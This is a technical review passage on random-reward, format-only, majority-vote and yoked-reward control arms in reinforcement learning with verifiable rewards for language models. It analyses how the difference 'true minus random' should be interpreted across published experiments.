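Mao and colleagues' experiment with random-token prompts is also relevant to memorised answers. Large changes in accuracy were common only with an instruction telling the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The starting model was an OLMo-2 checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, and the arms with and without the instruction used the same test of ordinary word problems.

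The model started at 20.5%. The best of 32 runs with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every score recorded in the 32 runs without it fell between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eight runs per arm.

The 68.5% result is far from typical, since the average fell slightly, but it still matters for explaining random-reward gains. The prompts contained no real problem, so the training questions could not have led the model to recall a memorised solution. Chen and colleagues' count of correct responses does not apply either, because a string of random tokens has no correct answer. Mao and colleagues conclude that the instruction was enough to make the model write something like a worked solution, and that chance rewards sometimes reinforced a useful way of doing so.

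There may be a simpler explanation, because the test used the same instruction and layout as the arm with the instruction. Changes learned in that arm had an obvious way to carry over, but changes learned from completely random prompts may not have affected how the model responds to a prompt that looks like a normal question. A third arm, with a mathematics instruction in different words and a different layout, would help to distinguish the two explanations. The random tokens also differed, since those in the completely random prompts excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer", while those in the random questions could include them.

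### Narrow and broad training prompts

In August 2026, Clay and colleagues tested whether random rewards have different effects when the training prompts cover one subject rather than many. They drew each reward uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of flipping a coin.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics questions from DeepScaleR or 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Training on the mathematics questions reproduced the gain that Shao and colleagues had found. With the chat prompts, the model barely improved on the MATH benchmark and got worse on AMC. Its entropy stayed low with the mathematics questions, but jumped at the first step with the chat prompts and remained high.

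The broad set for OLMo 3, a newer model from the same family as OLMo-2, contained 10,000 prompts split evenly between mathematics, code and instruction following. The narrow set again contained 100 mathematics prompts. The results below are for a version of OLMo 3 that had already been trained on example answers.

- With the broad prompts, entropy rose sharply at around step 400. Scores collapsed at the same point on GSM8K, on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and on IFEval, which tests instruction following.
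- With the narrow prompts, entropy fell slightly. GSM8K accuracy dropped from 86% to about 32% by step 400, while MMLU slipped only from about 65% to 62% and IFEval from about 79% to 77%.

Clay and colleagues explain both models' results through sharpening. On narrow prompts, random rewards would sharpen the model's responses in that subject, which could make them better or worse. On broad prompts, they would favour no particular behaviour and gradually erase what the model had learned.

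This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. A model that scores 86% on GSM8K probably favours the right answer to most questions, so sharpening its answers should have raised the score or left it about the same. The drop to 32% must have another cause, such as a rare bad habit becoming common. The drop is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' prediction that stronger models are more likely to benefit.

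The comparison also changes several things at once. The broad sets had 100 times as many prompts as the narrow ones, so each narrow prompt came up about 100 times as often over the same number of steps. For Qwen, the subject also changed from mathematics to everyday conversation. Clay and colleagues themselves argue that repetition pushes the model toward its favoured responses. But the Qwen gain cannot require heavy repetition, because Shao and colleagues found it without cutting DeepScaleR down to 100 questions. Training separately on 10,000 mathematics questions and on 100 chat prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the subject and how much from the number of prompts.

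### Why a random-reward result cannot be borrowed

The effect of random rewards depends on the combination of starting model, training prompts, algorithm and benchmark. A team therefore can't safely use a published result from a different setup as its control, even though running its own random-reward arm roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

A random-reward result from different prompts or a different model can misstate how much the checker contributes. Suppose a team trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true rewards on a broad mix of questions and gains 10 points on MATH-500. Next to the 21 points that Shao and colleagues gained with random rewards, the checker would appear to have done harm. But they trained on mathematics questions, and Clay and colleagues' result with chat prompts suggests that random rewards might add almost nothing on a broad mix. Nearly all of the 10 points would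 then depend on the checker. If the team instead used a flat random-reward result from Llama, it would credit the checker with gains that random rewards could also have produced in Qwen.

The effect of random rewards can differ between checkpoints of the same model. Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints are both versions of OLMo-2 7B, and the later one had trained on only about 0.1% more text. The algorithm also matters, since Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards changed accuracy under GRPO but not under RLOO. Even for a single trained model, the measured gain can depend on the benchmark. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the random-reward gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

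A team therefore has to run its own random-reward arm several times for each setting, because one lucky run can dominate an average. *Checking the Checkers* also recommends adding benchmarks published after the model's training data ends and checking for contamination, which the partial-question test does with little compute. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so a team working with another family would find few results close to its own setting.

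## Controls between random and true rewards

True rewards differ from coin flips in several ways besides tracking correctness. If a response hits the token limit before reaching an answer, the checker always gives it 0, but a fair coin rewards it half the time. True rewards therefore train the model to finish and to put its answer where the checker reads it. They also tend to favour the answer the model already gives most often, because that answer is often right. And they stop producing updates on questions the model has mastered, while random rewards keep producing them. None of these effects requires an answer key, but each can widen the gap between the true-reward and random-reward arms.

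Further arms can supply some of this information and withhold the rest.

| The reward consults | Arm | A response earns 1 if | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No reward | Never | Frozen model | Training steps that do not use the reward |
| Nothing | Random | A coin lands heads | No reward | Updates from uninformative rewards |
| Another copy's rewards | Yoked | The matching response in the other copy's run earned 1 | That other copy | Whether rewards depend on the model's own answers |
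| The text's form | Format-only | Its final answer is in the required place | Random | Learning the format, with any side effects |
| The model's other answers | Majority-vote | It matches the group's most common answer | Format-only | Reinforcing the answer the model already favours |
| The answer key | True | It matches the key | Majority-vote | Knowing the right answer when the most common one is wrong |

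A no-reward arm differs from the frozen model only if training includes something besides the reward, such as an extra loss. The arms also overlap, because a majority-vote reward can go only to a response whose answer the program can extract, so it also trains the model on some of the format.

### Rewarding only the format

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a format-only reward added 13.8 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. A small experiment described in a forum post had the opposite result. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K questions, with a reward for wrapping the final answer in a pair of tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The accuracy measure took the last number in each response as its answer, so missing tags cannot explain the low scores.

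Most of the change came within 20 steps, by which point format compliance had reached 0.968 and accuracy had dropped to 0.060. A format reward scores a worked solution no higher than a bare guess inside the tags, so the model may have learned to guess. Once every response in a group had the right format, the rewards were equal and the updates stopped, so training could not restore the lost accuracy. With a reward that weighted correctness at 70% and format at 30%, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and compliance from 0.390 to 0.838.

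The fall in accuracy is unlikely to be measurement noise, since it appeared at all five checks after the start. But the result comes from one run, with one random seed, on a model smaller than nearly all those in the public random-reward experiments, and it was reported in a forum post, without peer review. The run shows that a format reward can destroy accuracy, but not how often that happens or whether it would happen in a larger model.

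A format-only arm is therefore a poor measure of how much of a true-reward gain comes from format. Unlike the format-only arm, the true-reward arm learns the format under a reward that also depends on getting the answer right. Scoring the same outputs with a more lenient extractor, as Lyu did, measures the format gain more directly.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Five of its answers are 12, and the other three are 15, 9 and 20. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each answer of 12 and 0 to the rest, whether or not 12 is correct. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from a true reward.

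| Answer | Responses | Majority-vote advantage | True-reward advantage if 12 is right | True-reward advantage if 15 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| 15 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 | 2.65 |
| 9 or 20 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.38 |

If 12 is right, the two rewards are identical and the answer key adds nothing. If 15 is right, the majority-vote reward discourages the only correct response and encourages the five that share a mistake. That mistake can then become more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates a case in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round.

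In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, the program took a vote, and GRPO trained on 32 of them. The program repeated the vote at every step, so the labels could improve as the model did. The table gives accuracy before and after training, in per cent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

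| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Unlike random rewards, the majority vote clearly helped Llama. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) found an average gain of 20.4 points from the same method across 42 model-benchmark combinations, with three seeds each. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the real answer key, accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with the majority vote.

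Some of the gain may have come from more responses finishing within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average response length fell from 2,339 tokens before training to 624 afterwards, and its accuracy rose by 45.4 points. On the hardest level, where responses shortened less, accuracy rose by 16.8 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model's lack of relevant prior knowledge, and both causes could contribute. A format-only arm with the same token limit would help separate them.

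### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

On AIME 2024, at the start of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training, the vote picked the correct answer on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched what the answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that even when the vote was wrong, most of them differed from the voted answer and correctly earned 0.

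The 92% match rate makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, two of them are 12, and the other six are all different. Majority vote gives the two 12s a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so six of the eight rewards match those from the answer key. But the answer key would give all eight answers 0 and produce no update, while the majority-vote rewards train the model to answer 12.

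Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation. Each update combines the gradients from many questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the combined majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the gradients from other questions outweighed the gradient from the wrong label.

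This works only if the mistakes on different questions do not push the weights in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues tested that condition by corrupting about 20% of the true rewards in two ways. The estimated cosine between the expected update and the true one stayed at about 1 when they flipped rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The majority vote's errors were nearly as unrelated to each other as random rewards, and its expected update matched the true one, within error, on all five models.

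Majority-vote and true rewards still led to different models. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with true rewards. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with majority-vote rewards, compared with 9.9 points with true rewards. The apparent benefit of the answer key therefore depends on the measure, at 2.5 points for single answers and about 7 points for votes.

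### When the majority vote fails

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on many individual problems falls. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through majority-vote training of three models. They found that 44.5% of problems were solvable from the start and stayed so, 21.6% started solvable but lost accuracy, and 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The losses were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

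On the problems that Llama lost or never solved, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of steps early in training and almost never by the last third. Lin and colleagues conclude that once a wrong answer starts winning the vote, the right one rarely wins it again. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that a small Qwen model lost some AMC solutions that its initial vote had contained.

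Llama still solved some degraded problems some of the time, if the accuracy and degradation results describe the same checkpoint. Its average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% under this training, but perfect accuracy on all the problems that did not degrade would contribute only 46.2 points. Lin and colleagues compared only methods that train without an answer key, so their comparison doesn't show how many problems would also degrade under true rewards.

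Long training can cause a more general collapse, in which agreement approaches 100% while accuracy falls, sometimes until the model gives every question the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding explains the difference with a model in which each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another. Each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, where N is the number of problems, while the shared one collects updates from all of them. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives a shared bias more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

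N = ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Ding confirmed the pattern in simulations. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, but neither test used a full language model.

Ding's account is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' results, because in both the harm depends on errors sharing a direction. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, and over the nine steps they analysed most closely, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A majority-vote arm that performs like the true-reward arm early in training may therefore fall behind later, so a comparison should report how far into training it was made.

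### Shuffled and meaningless training text

A control can also remove information by scrambling a training signal's content while keeping its form. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, did this with an auxiliary loss, a training objective added alongside the reward. Wang trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that a model performs through text commands. In some arms, Wang also trained the model to reproduce a short description of its next observation.

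Wang replaced the true descriptions with shuffled ones, random words in the same format, or random words alone. A replay arm had no descriptions but made a second pass over the reinforcement-learning data to match the extra computation. The table gives the share of tasks completed. The training scores are averages of the last six checks, and the final test used 140 games.

| Extra training | Training score, first seed | Training score, mean of three seeds | Final test, first seed |
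|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 46.7% | 42.9% |
| Replay | 48.9% | Not run | 48.6% |
| True descriptions | 69.3% | 60.9% | 68.6% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 76.0% | 61.8% | 81.4% |
| Random words, same format | 73.4% | 70.6% | 87.1% |
| Random words alone | 61.5% | Not run | 67.9% |

Wang concludes that the extra update acts as a regularizer, a constraint that steadies training regardless of the update's content. Without the shuffled and random arms, readers would naturally have concluded that predicting the next observation helps an agent plan. Computation alone does not explain the gain, since replay did not improve the training score and its small lead on the final test was within the margin of error. It remains unclear why meaningless text helps so much.

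These arms are placebo controls for the auxiliary loss. Every arm in the table kept the true reward for completing the task, and only the extra text changed, so the results cannot show that a random reward would work as well as a true one.

Wang also rewarded the predictions with a small bonus when they became more accurate, and task success collapsed to 1.0%. When every attempt in a group fails, only the bonuses differ, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them as influential as success. Bonuses of 0.1 and 0 give advantages of 1 and −1, just as rewards of 1 and 0 would. A random bonus with the same variance, used as a placebo, reduced success to 23.4% without a collapse, so noise added to a rare true reward can do considerable harm.

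The result for the auxiliary loss also has limits. With Qwen3-8B, two of three runs trained on the true descriptions fell to zero success, while a run with shuffled descriptions reached 78.6%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the true descriptions added 11.0 points with one seed and subtracted 9.9 with another.

### Yoked rewards

Researchers can also scramble rewards by giving one copy of a model the rewards that another copy earned. The method comes from research on animal learning. In a classic experiment, one dog in each pair could end its electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its yoked partner received shocks of the same number and duration whatever it did.

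Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied the design to copies of Qwen3-0.6B playing a game in which they chose A or B twice. The first copy in each pair earned a reward 90% of the time for choosing B and then A, and 10% of the time for any other sequence. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own choices. Both copies also received a supervised update on a second game at every step. A third copy received only the supervised updates and no rewards.

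Unlike coin flips, yoking matches the number and timing of rewards. In the first eight pairs, the copies with control chose the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, so they would have earned a reward about 89% of the time. A fair coin would have given a reward 50% of the time throughout. In RLVR, yoking would also remove the mismatch in how many groups produce an update, because a group with equal rewards in the first copy's run would also have equal rewards in the yoked copy's run.

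The two copies would have to sample their responses with different random seeds, because with the same seeds their first responses would be identical and the yoked copy would receive true rewards for them. The checker would also affect the yoked copy, because the number of rewards for each question depends on how often the first copy got it right. Mao and colleagues' proof that a different checker would leave the run unchanged therefore applies to coin flips but not to yoked rewards.

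Schulz measured how fast each copy later learned a new game, rather than its accuracy on the first one. The score was the average improvement in expected reward, minus a small penalty for some choices, over 32 updates. Across eight independently trained starting models, the copies with control improved by 3.24 points more than their yoked twins and 3.81 points more than the copies with no reward. Yoked copies did about as well as copies with no reward, so the difference arose mostly because informative rewards helped, not because uninformative ones did harm. Without the no-reward copies, Schulz could not have distinguished these two explanations.

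Despite the yoking, the copies practised different answers. Those with control settled on one sequence, while their twins drifted toward choices that avoided the penalty. When other copies trained on the first group's answers without the rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the no-reward copies, which was most of the 3.81-point difference. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies in each pair trained on the same prewritten answers and received two rewards for every eight plays. One copy was rewarded after a particular answer and the other at random. The first copy still learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average.

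The experiments trained only some of the weights of small models on button games, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about RLVR on mathematics. But a comparison of final accuracy would have missed the effect in the first experiment, because both groups reached the same performance on the new game after 16 updates and differed only in speed.

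## What each difference estimates, and where true minus random misleads

The four arms give six pairwise differences in accuracy, and each measures something different. F, R, M and T are the mean accuracies of the frozen, random-reward, majority-vote and true-reward arms over many training runs, so the score from a single run is only an estimate. The last column of the table uses the MATH-500 gains, in percentage points, that Shao and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

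| Difference | Name | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − F | Total gain | How much does accuracy rise when the model trains with a checker? | 29.1 |
| R − F | Null effect | How much does it rise or fall when the same training uses coin flips? | 21.4 |
| T − R | Naive difference | How much better is training with a checker than training with coin flips? | 7.7 |
| T − M | Gain beyond majority voting | How much better is training with a checker than rewarding the model's own most common answer? | 2.0 |

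Each row describes an estimand, the exact quantity that a comparison is meant to measure. The estimand includes the starting model, training prompts, algorithm, number of steps and test, because the checker's effect can't be measured without specifying them.

If the two arms differ only in their rewards, T − R correctly measures the quantity in its row, the effect of replacing coin flips with a checker in that setup. It misleads when people read it as the part of the gain that came from the answer key.

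### Splitting the total gain

Gao (2026), in *A Pre-Registered Causal Partition of Self-Consistency Elicitation and Reward Design in RLVR*, the first version of *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, splits the total gain into three parts:

T − F = (R − F) + (M − R) + (T − M)

The differences R − F, M − R and T − M add up to T − F because R and M cancel. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the total gain of 29.1 points splits into 21.4 from R − F, 5.7 from M − R and 2.0 from T − M.

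Other accounts of the same project give slightly different gains. The abstract that Chandak and colleagues quote lists 28.8 points for true rewards and 26.5 for majority vote, and Lambert's post on Interconnects gives lower figures for all three arms.

| Where the gains appear | T − F | R − F | M − R | T − M | T − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, June 2025 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
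| Abstract quoted by Chandak and colleagues | 28.8 | 21.4 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Interconnects | 24.6 | 15.8 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 8.8 |

The general picture is the same in all three rows, but the smallest part, T − M, varies from 26% of the naive difference in the first row to 31% in the second and 16% in the third. A gap of 2 points on MATH-500 is only ten questions.

Gao calls R − F the null effect, M − R elicitation and T − M reward design. Gao uses "elicitation" more narrowly than usual, to mean only the benefit of reinforcing the model's most common answer. If random rewards brought out an ability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had, that was elicitation in the ordinary sense, but it counts as part of the null effect under Gao's definitions.

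The two papers also define M differently. Shao and colleagues kept the majority labels fixed, while Gao took a new vote in each group during training. The identity holds under both definitions, but the sizes of M − R and T − M may differ.

The identity holds for any four numbers. It would still hold if M were the score of an unrelated model, so the parts adding up to the total is no evidence that they correspond to separate causes. All the trained copies start from the same frozen model, so the formula does not describe successive stages of training, although it looks as if it does. No copy trains on coin flips first and then on majority votes.

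### What majority voting accounts for

The last two parts of the identity add up to the naive difference:

T − R = (M − R) + (T − M)

The naive difference therefore includes whatever majority-vote training gains over random-reward training, even though majority-vote training needs no answer key. In the example, that gain is 5.7 of the 7.7 points, or 74%. Reading all 7.7 points as the value of the answer key would overstate that value almost fourfold.

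Gao's conclusion that T − R is systematically biased is correct if the target is T − M, and the bias is then exactly M − R. But in a well-matched experiment, T − R measures without bias how much better a checker is than coin flips. Whether T − R is biased therefore depends on which quantity people want when they ask what the reward contributed.

Which difference to use depends on the decision at hand. A team that has unlabelled questions and is deciding whether to pay for an answer key should look at T − M, because majority voting doesn't need one. A researcher who wants to know whether the content of the reward mattered at all should look at T − R. For that researcher, a majority vote counts as a real signal because it scores responses by their content. Shao and colleagues similarly class majority-vote and format rewards as "weak", and only random and incorrect rewards as "spurious". Gao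 calls majority voting itself "spurious", so the two papers are easy to misread side by side.

### When the two arms improve in different ways

Subtracting R from T removes the effect of the training process only if that effect is the same in both arms. Shao and colleagues published enough detail to check this for one pair of runs.

At the start, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code on 325 of the 500 MATH-500 questions. After 150 steps of coin flips it did so on 410. After 150 steps of true rewards it did so on only 237, so the two copies had moved in opposite directions. The next table sorts the questions by whether the model used code before and after training, and counts how many more it answered correctly. (Some of the printed question counts for the random arm do not add up, so the counts here are the ones that the reported percentages imply.)

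| Code before → after | True arm: questions | True arm: extra correct | Random arm: questions | Random arm: extra correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes → yes | 165 | 14 | 268 | −9 |
| Yes → no | 160 | 32 | 57 | 7 |
| No → yes | 72 | 36 | 142 | 64 |
| No → no | 103 | 62 | 33 | 16 |
| All | 500 | 144 | 500 | 78 |

In the random arm, 64 of the 78 extra correct answers (82%) came from questions on which the model switched to code. In the true arm, 36 of 144 (25%) did, and the largest group of gains came from questions that the model answered without code both times. Subtracting 78 from 144 therefore removes 64 gains from switching to code, when the true arm had only 36.

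There is only one run per arm, and the rows contain different questions in each arm, so the two copies may have learned to solve many of the same questions in different ways. If so, T − R can understate how much of the true arm's gain depended on the checker. Suppose a frozen model solves 50 of 100 questions. Coin-flip training happens to make it write out its working, and it solves 20 more. Training with a checker instead improves its algebra, and it solves 28 more than the frozen model, including the same 20. T − R is 8 points, but all 28 gains in the true arm depended on the checker, because the model's algebra would not have improved without it. The random arm shows only that the model could also have learned to solve 20 of those 28 questions another way.

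For a buyer, 8 points is still the right figure, since random rewards would have produced the other 20 without a checker. But it is wrong as an account of what caused the gain in the true arm. The null effect of 21.4 points in the real experiment has the same ambiguity. It shows that most of a 29-point gain was available without a checker, but not that the true-reward copy got most of its gain in the same way as the random one.

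The naive difference also depends on when training stops. At step 150, the true arm scored 78.2% and the random arm 65.0%, a difference of 13.2 points. By step 300, the true arm had barely changed, but the random arm had risen to about 70.8%, which reduced the difference to 7.7 points. The naive difference therefore fell from 46% of the total gain to 26%. Random rewards work slowly in this model, so T − R partly measures speed early in training.

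### When random rewards do harm

If random rewards lower accuracy, R is below F and the naive difference is larger than the total gain. Suppose a model scores 50% before training, 40% after training with random rewards and 60% after training with true rewards. The total gain is 10 points, but the naive difference is 20.

Whether 20 is a fair figure for the checker's contribution depends on the source of the harm, which can't be determined from the four scores. If hundreds of updates damage this model whatever the reward is, for example because the learning rate is unsuitable, then the checker's information had to offset 10 points of damage before it could add anything, and 20 is about right. If the harm instead comes from random updates that change the model in bad ways, and training on the true reward avoids those changes, then the extra 10 points reflect only the harm of using a bad reward.

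True minus random can be large even when training on true rewards doesn't improve the model. In Clay and colleagues' narrow-prompt run, random rewards lowered OLMo 3's GSM8K score by about 54 points. If a copy trained on true rewards had gained nothing, true minus random would still have been about 54 points.

Percentage shares also stop making sense when one part of the difference is negative. If majority-vote training does worse than training on coin-flip rewards, M − R is negative and T − M is more than 100% of T − R. For example, if R is 50%, M is 45% and T is 60%, the naive difference is 10 points and the gain beyond majority voting is 15 points, or 150% of the naive difference. Points are safer to report than percentages, particularly when the naive difference is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the parts.

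### How the choice of arms changes the split

Shao and colleagues also trained a copy with a format-only reward, which gained 13.8 points. Putting that arm between the random and majority-vote arms gives a four-part split of the same total:

29.1 = 21.4 − 7.6 + 13.3 + 2.0

Learning the format now appears to lower the score by 7.6 points, and following the majority appears to raise it by 13.3 points instead of 5.7, although no model's score has changed. M − R compares the majority-vote reward with a random reward, and M minus the format-only score compares it with a format reward, so neither measures the value of majority voting in general. The gain over the frozen model is 27.1 points.

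Another arm in the same study trained on a single question with its correct answer and gained 26.0 points. Its gain splits the naive difference into 4.6 points between the random-reward and single-question arms and 3.1 points between the single-question and true-reward arms. This may show that labelling matters little, but the single-question arm also trained on different prompts from the others. The 4.6 points therefore combine the effect of one correct label with the effect of repeating one question for the whole run.

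Each part of the gain has a definite meaning when researchers choose arms that suit a decision, such as whether to buy labels. When they quote a part, they should name the two arms it compares, because "elicitation accounts for 5.7 points" is meaningless without them.

### What true minus random gets right

T − R does not depend on the frozen score, F. This is an advantage when F is in doubt. Frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8% with the best of Shao and colleagues' five prompts. If F were 68.8% and the trained scores stayed the same, the null effect would shrink from 21.4 points to 2.0, but the naive difference would still be 7.7.

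Trained scores seem to change little with the prompt, at least for some prompts. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training with other prompts, three led to similar final performance, although the frozen model had scored 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% with them. The total gain for this model therefore depends partly on which prompt the researchers used.

Errors in F drop out, but an error that affects R and T differently remains in the result. Suppose the grader reads only boxed answers, and true rewards teach the model to box its answers but random rewards do not. Some correct but unboxed answers in the random arm then count as wrong, which makes the naive difference too large. A token limit that cuts off one arm's responses more often than the other's also distorts the difference.

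### A simulator of the four arms

Gao's main evidence comes from a tabular simulator of GRPO, which replaces the language model with a table of answer probabilities. The key setting is prior strength, the share of problems on which the simulated model's most common answer is right. The study varies it over five levels from 20% to 80%.

T − M is 139% of the naive difference at 20% and 5% at 80%. The abstract prints the first figure as 0.139, apparently a misplaced decimal point, since the share must exceed 100% when majority voting does worse than coin flips. Two of the levels are shown below in points, with T − R and M − R calculated by dividing the reported T − M by its reported share.

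| Prior strength | T − R | M − R | T − M | T − M as a share of T − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 29.5 | −5.3 | 34.8 | 118% |
| 80% | about 14 | about 13 | 0.7 | 5% |

Majority voting helps when the most common answer is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong, so M − R passes through zero somewhere in between. Near that point, at prior strengths of roughly 25% to 50%, Gao can sometimes give only a range for the split.

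A second simulated experiment used a 2×2×2 factorial design, which runs every combination of two settings for each of three factors. One factor was prior strength, set at 35% or 80%. The effects of prior strength and reward did not simply add. Their interaction was −8.9 points, 38.5% of the size of the effect of prior strength. Gao takes this as evidence that the match between model and reward drives the results, and against an explanation based on filtering.

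The identity holds by arithmetic even when there is an interaction, but its parts then have no fixed size. M − R is −5 points for one simulated model and 13 for another, so a researcher who measured it on the first model could not use it to correct the naive difference for the second.

So far, the simulator results support the claim that T − R mixes two things and that the mixture changes with the model. However, R and F are almost equal in the simulator, so the null effect, R − F, is practically zero, whereas in Shao and colleagues' experiment it was 21.4 of 29.1 points. The simulator uses a table of answers, which has no general behavior, such as writing code, that a chance series of updates could make more common across hundreds of questions at once. It therefore leaves out the effect that led people to run random-reward arms.

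This matters for Gao's "re-audits" of two published results, which simulate a strong and a weak model rather than reanalysing the published data. The verdict is "elicitation dominated" for the strong model, with an elicitation share of 98%, and "reward design dominated" for the weak one, with a reward-design share of 118%. The published gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B divide differently. Majority-vote rewards added 5.7 points more than coin-flip rewards, which is 74% of the naive difference but only 20% of the total gain. The null effect was by far the largest part of the total gain.

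The verdict on the weak model also fails the paper's own test. The stated formula for a share uses absolute sizes, so that no share can exceed 100%. With the figures for a prior strength of 35%, it gives

34.8 ÷ (34.8 + 5.3) = 0.87

The cutoff for calling a result dominated is 0.90. The 118% figure uses a different formula, which divides by the naive difference. Most of the simulated weak model's naive difference still depends on the answer key, so the error affects the "dominated" label more than the underlying finding.

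Based on the results, Gao advises teams to treat a better reward as a low priority if prior strength is at least 65%. If it is 35% or less, majority-vote training may do harm, and a better reward is a high priority. For values in between, Gao recommends running all four arms. Gao suggests estimating prior strength from the accuracy of single sampled answers.

A result from Zuo and colleagues casts doubt on the lower threshold. Majority-vote training more than tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, although its starting accuracy of 12.9% was well within the range where majority voting supposedly hurts. Part of the discrepancy arises because that figure measures single samples, and the model's most common answer was right about three times as often, at 37%. But even 37% is close to the level at which majority voting does harm in the simulator. Real models can avoid that harm because,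 as Wilson and colleagues found, the gradients from other questions usually outweigh a wrong label. The thresholds should be treated as properties of the simulator until someone tests them on language models.

### Small GRPO runs on real models

Gao also trained two small language models with GRPO on GSM8K, using all four arms. The runs lasted 80 steps, with six responses per question and a penalty for drifting from the frozen model. They updated only a small set of added weights. The test had 50 questions. The table gives accuracies in per cent and differences in percentage points.

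| Model | F | R | M | T | R − F | M − R | T − M | T − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 | 44 | 48 | 58 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50 | 48 | 46 | 52 | −2 | −2 | 6 | 4 |

The Llama row shows both odd results that a negative part can cause. Its naive difference is 4 points, twice its total gain. Its gain beyond majority voting is 6 points, which is 150% of the naive difference, compared with 71% for Qwen.

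Gao reads the table as confirming three predictions of the simulator: random rewards do nothing, majority voting helps the strong model and hurts the weak one, and the naive difference means different things for different models. With 50 test questions, though, each question is worth 2 points. Majority voting beat coin flips by two questions for Qwen and lost by one for Llama, so the change of sign rests on three answers. The standard error of a single accuracy near 50% is

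√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.07, or about 7 points

If the two scores in a comparison were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 10 points. The error may be smaller here because both models answer the same questions, but it is hardly small enough for a 2-point difference to be meaningful. The most convincing result in the table is that true rewards beat coin flips for Qwen, by seven questions.

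Gao acknowledges noise of a few points and asks readers to rely on the sign of each term, not its size. But the signs are also unreliable when the terms are this close to zero, because a few points of noise can turn 2 into −2.

The models are also a poor test of the prediction about strength. Llama is the "weak" model in this comparison, but it started at 50% and Qwen at 44%, so Llama has the stronger prior on this task by the paper's suggested measure. Both models fall between 35% and 65%, where the advice is to expect uncertain results.

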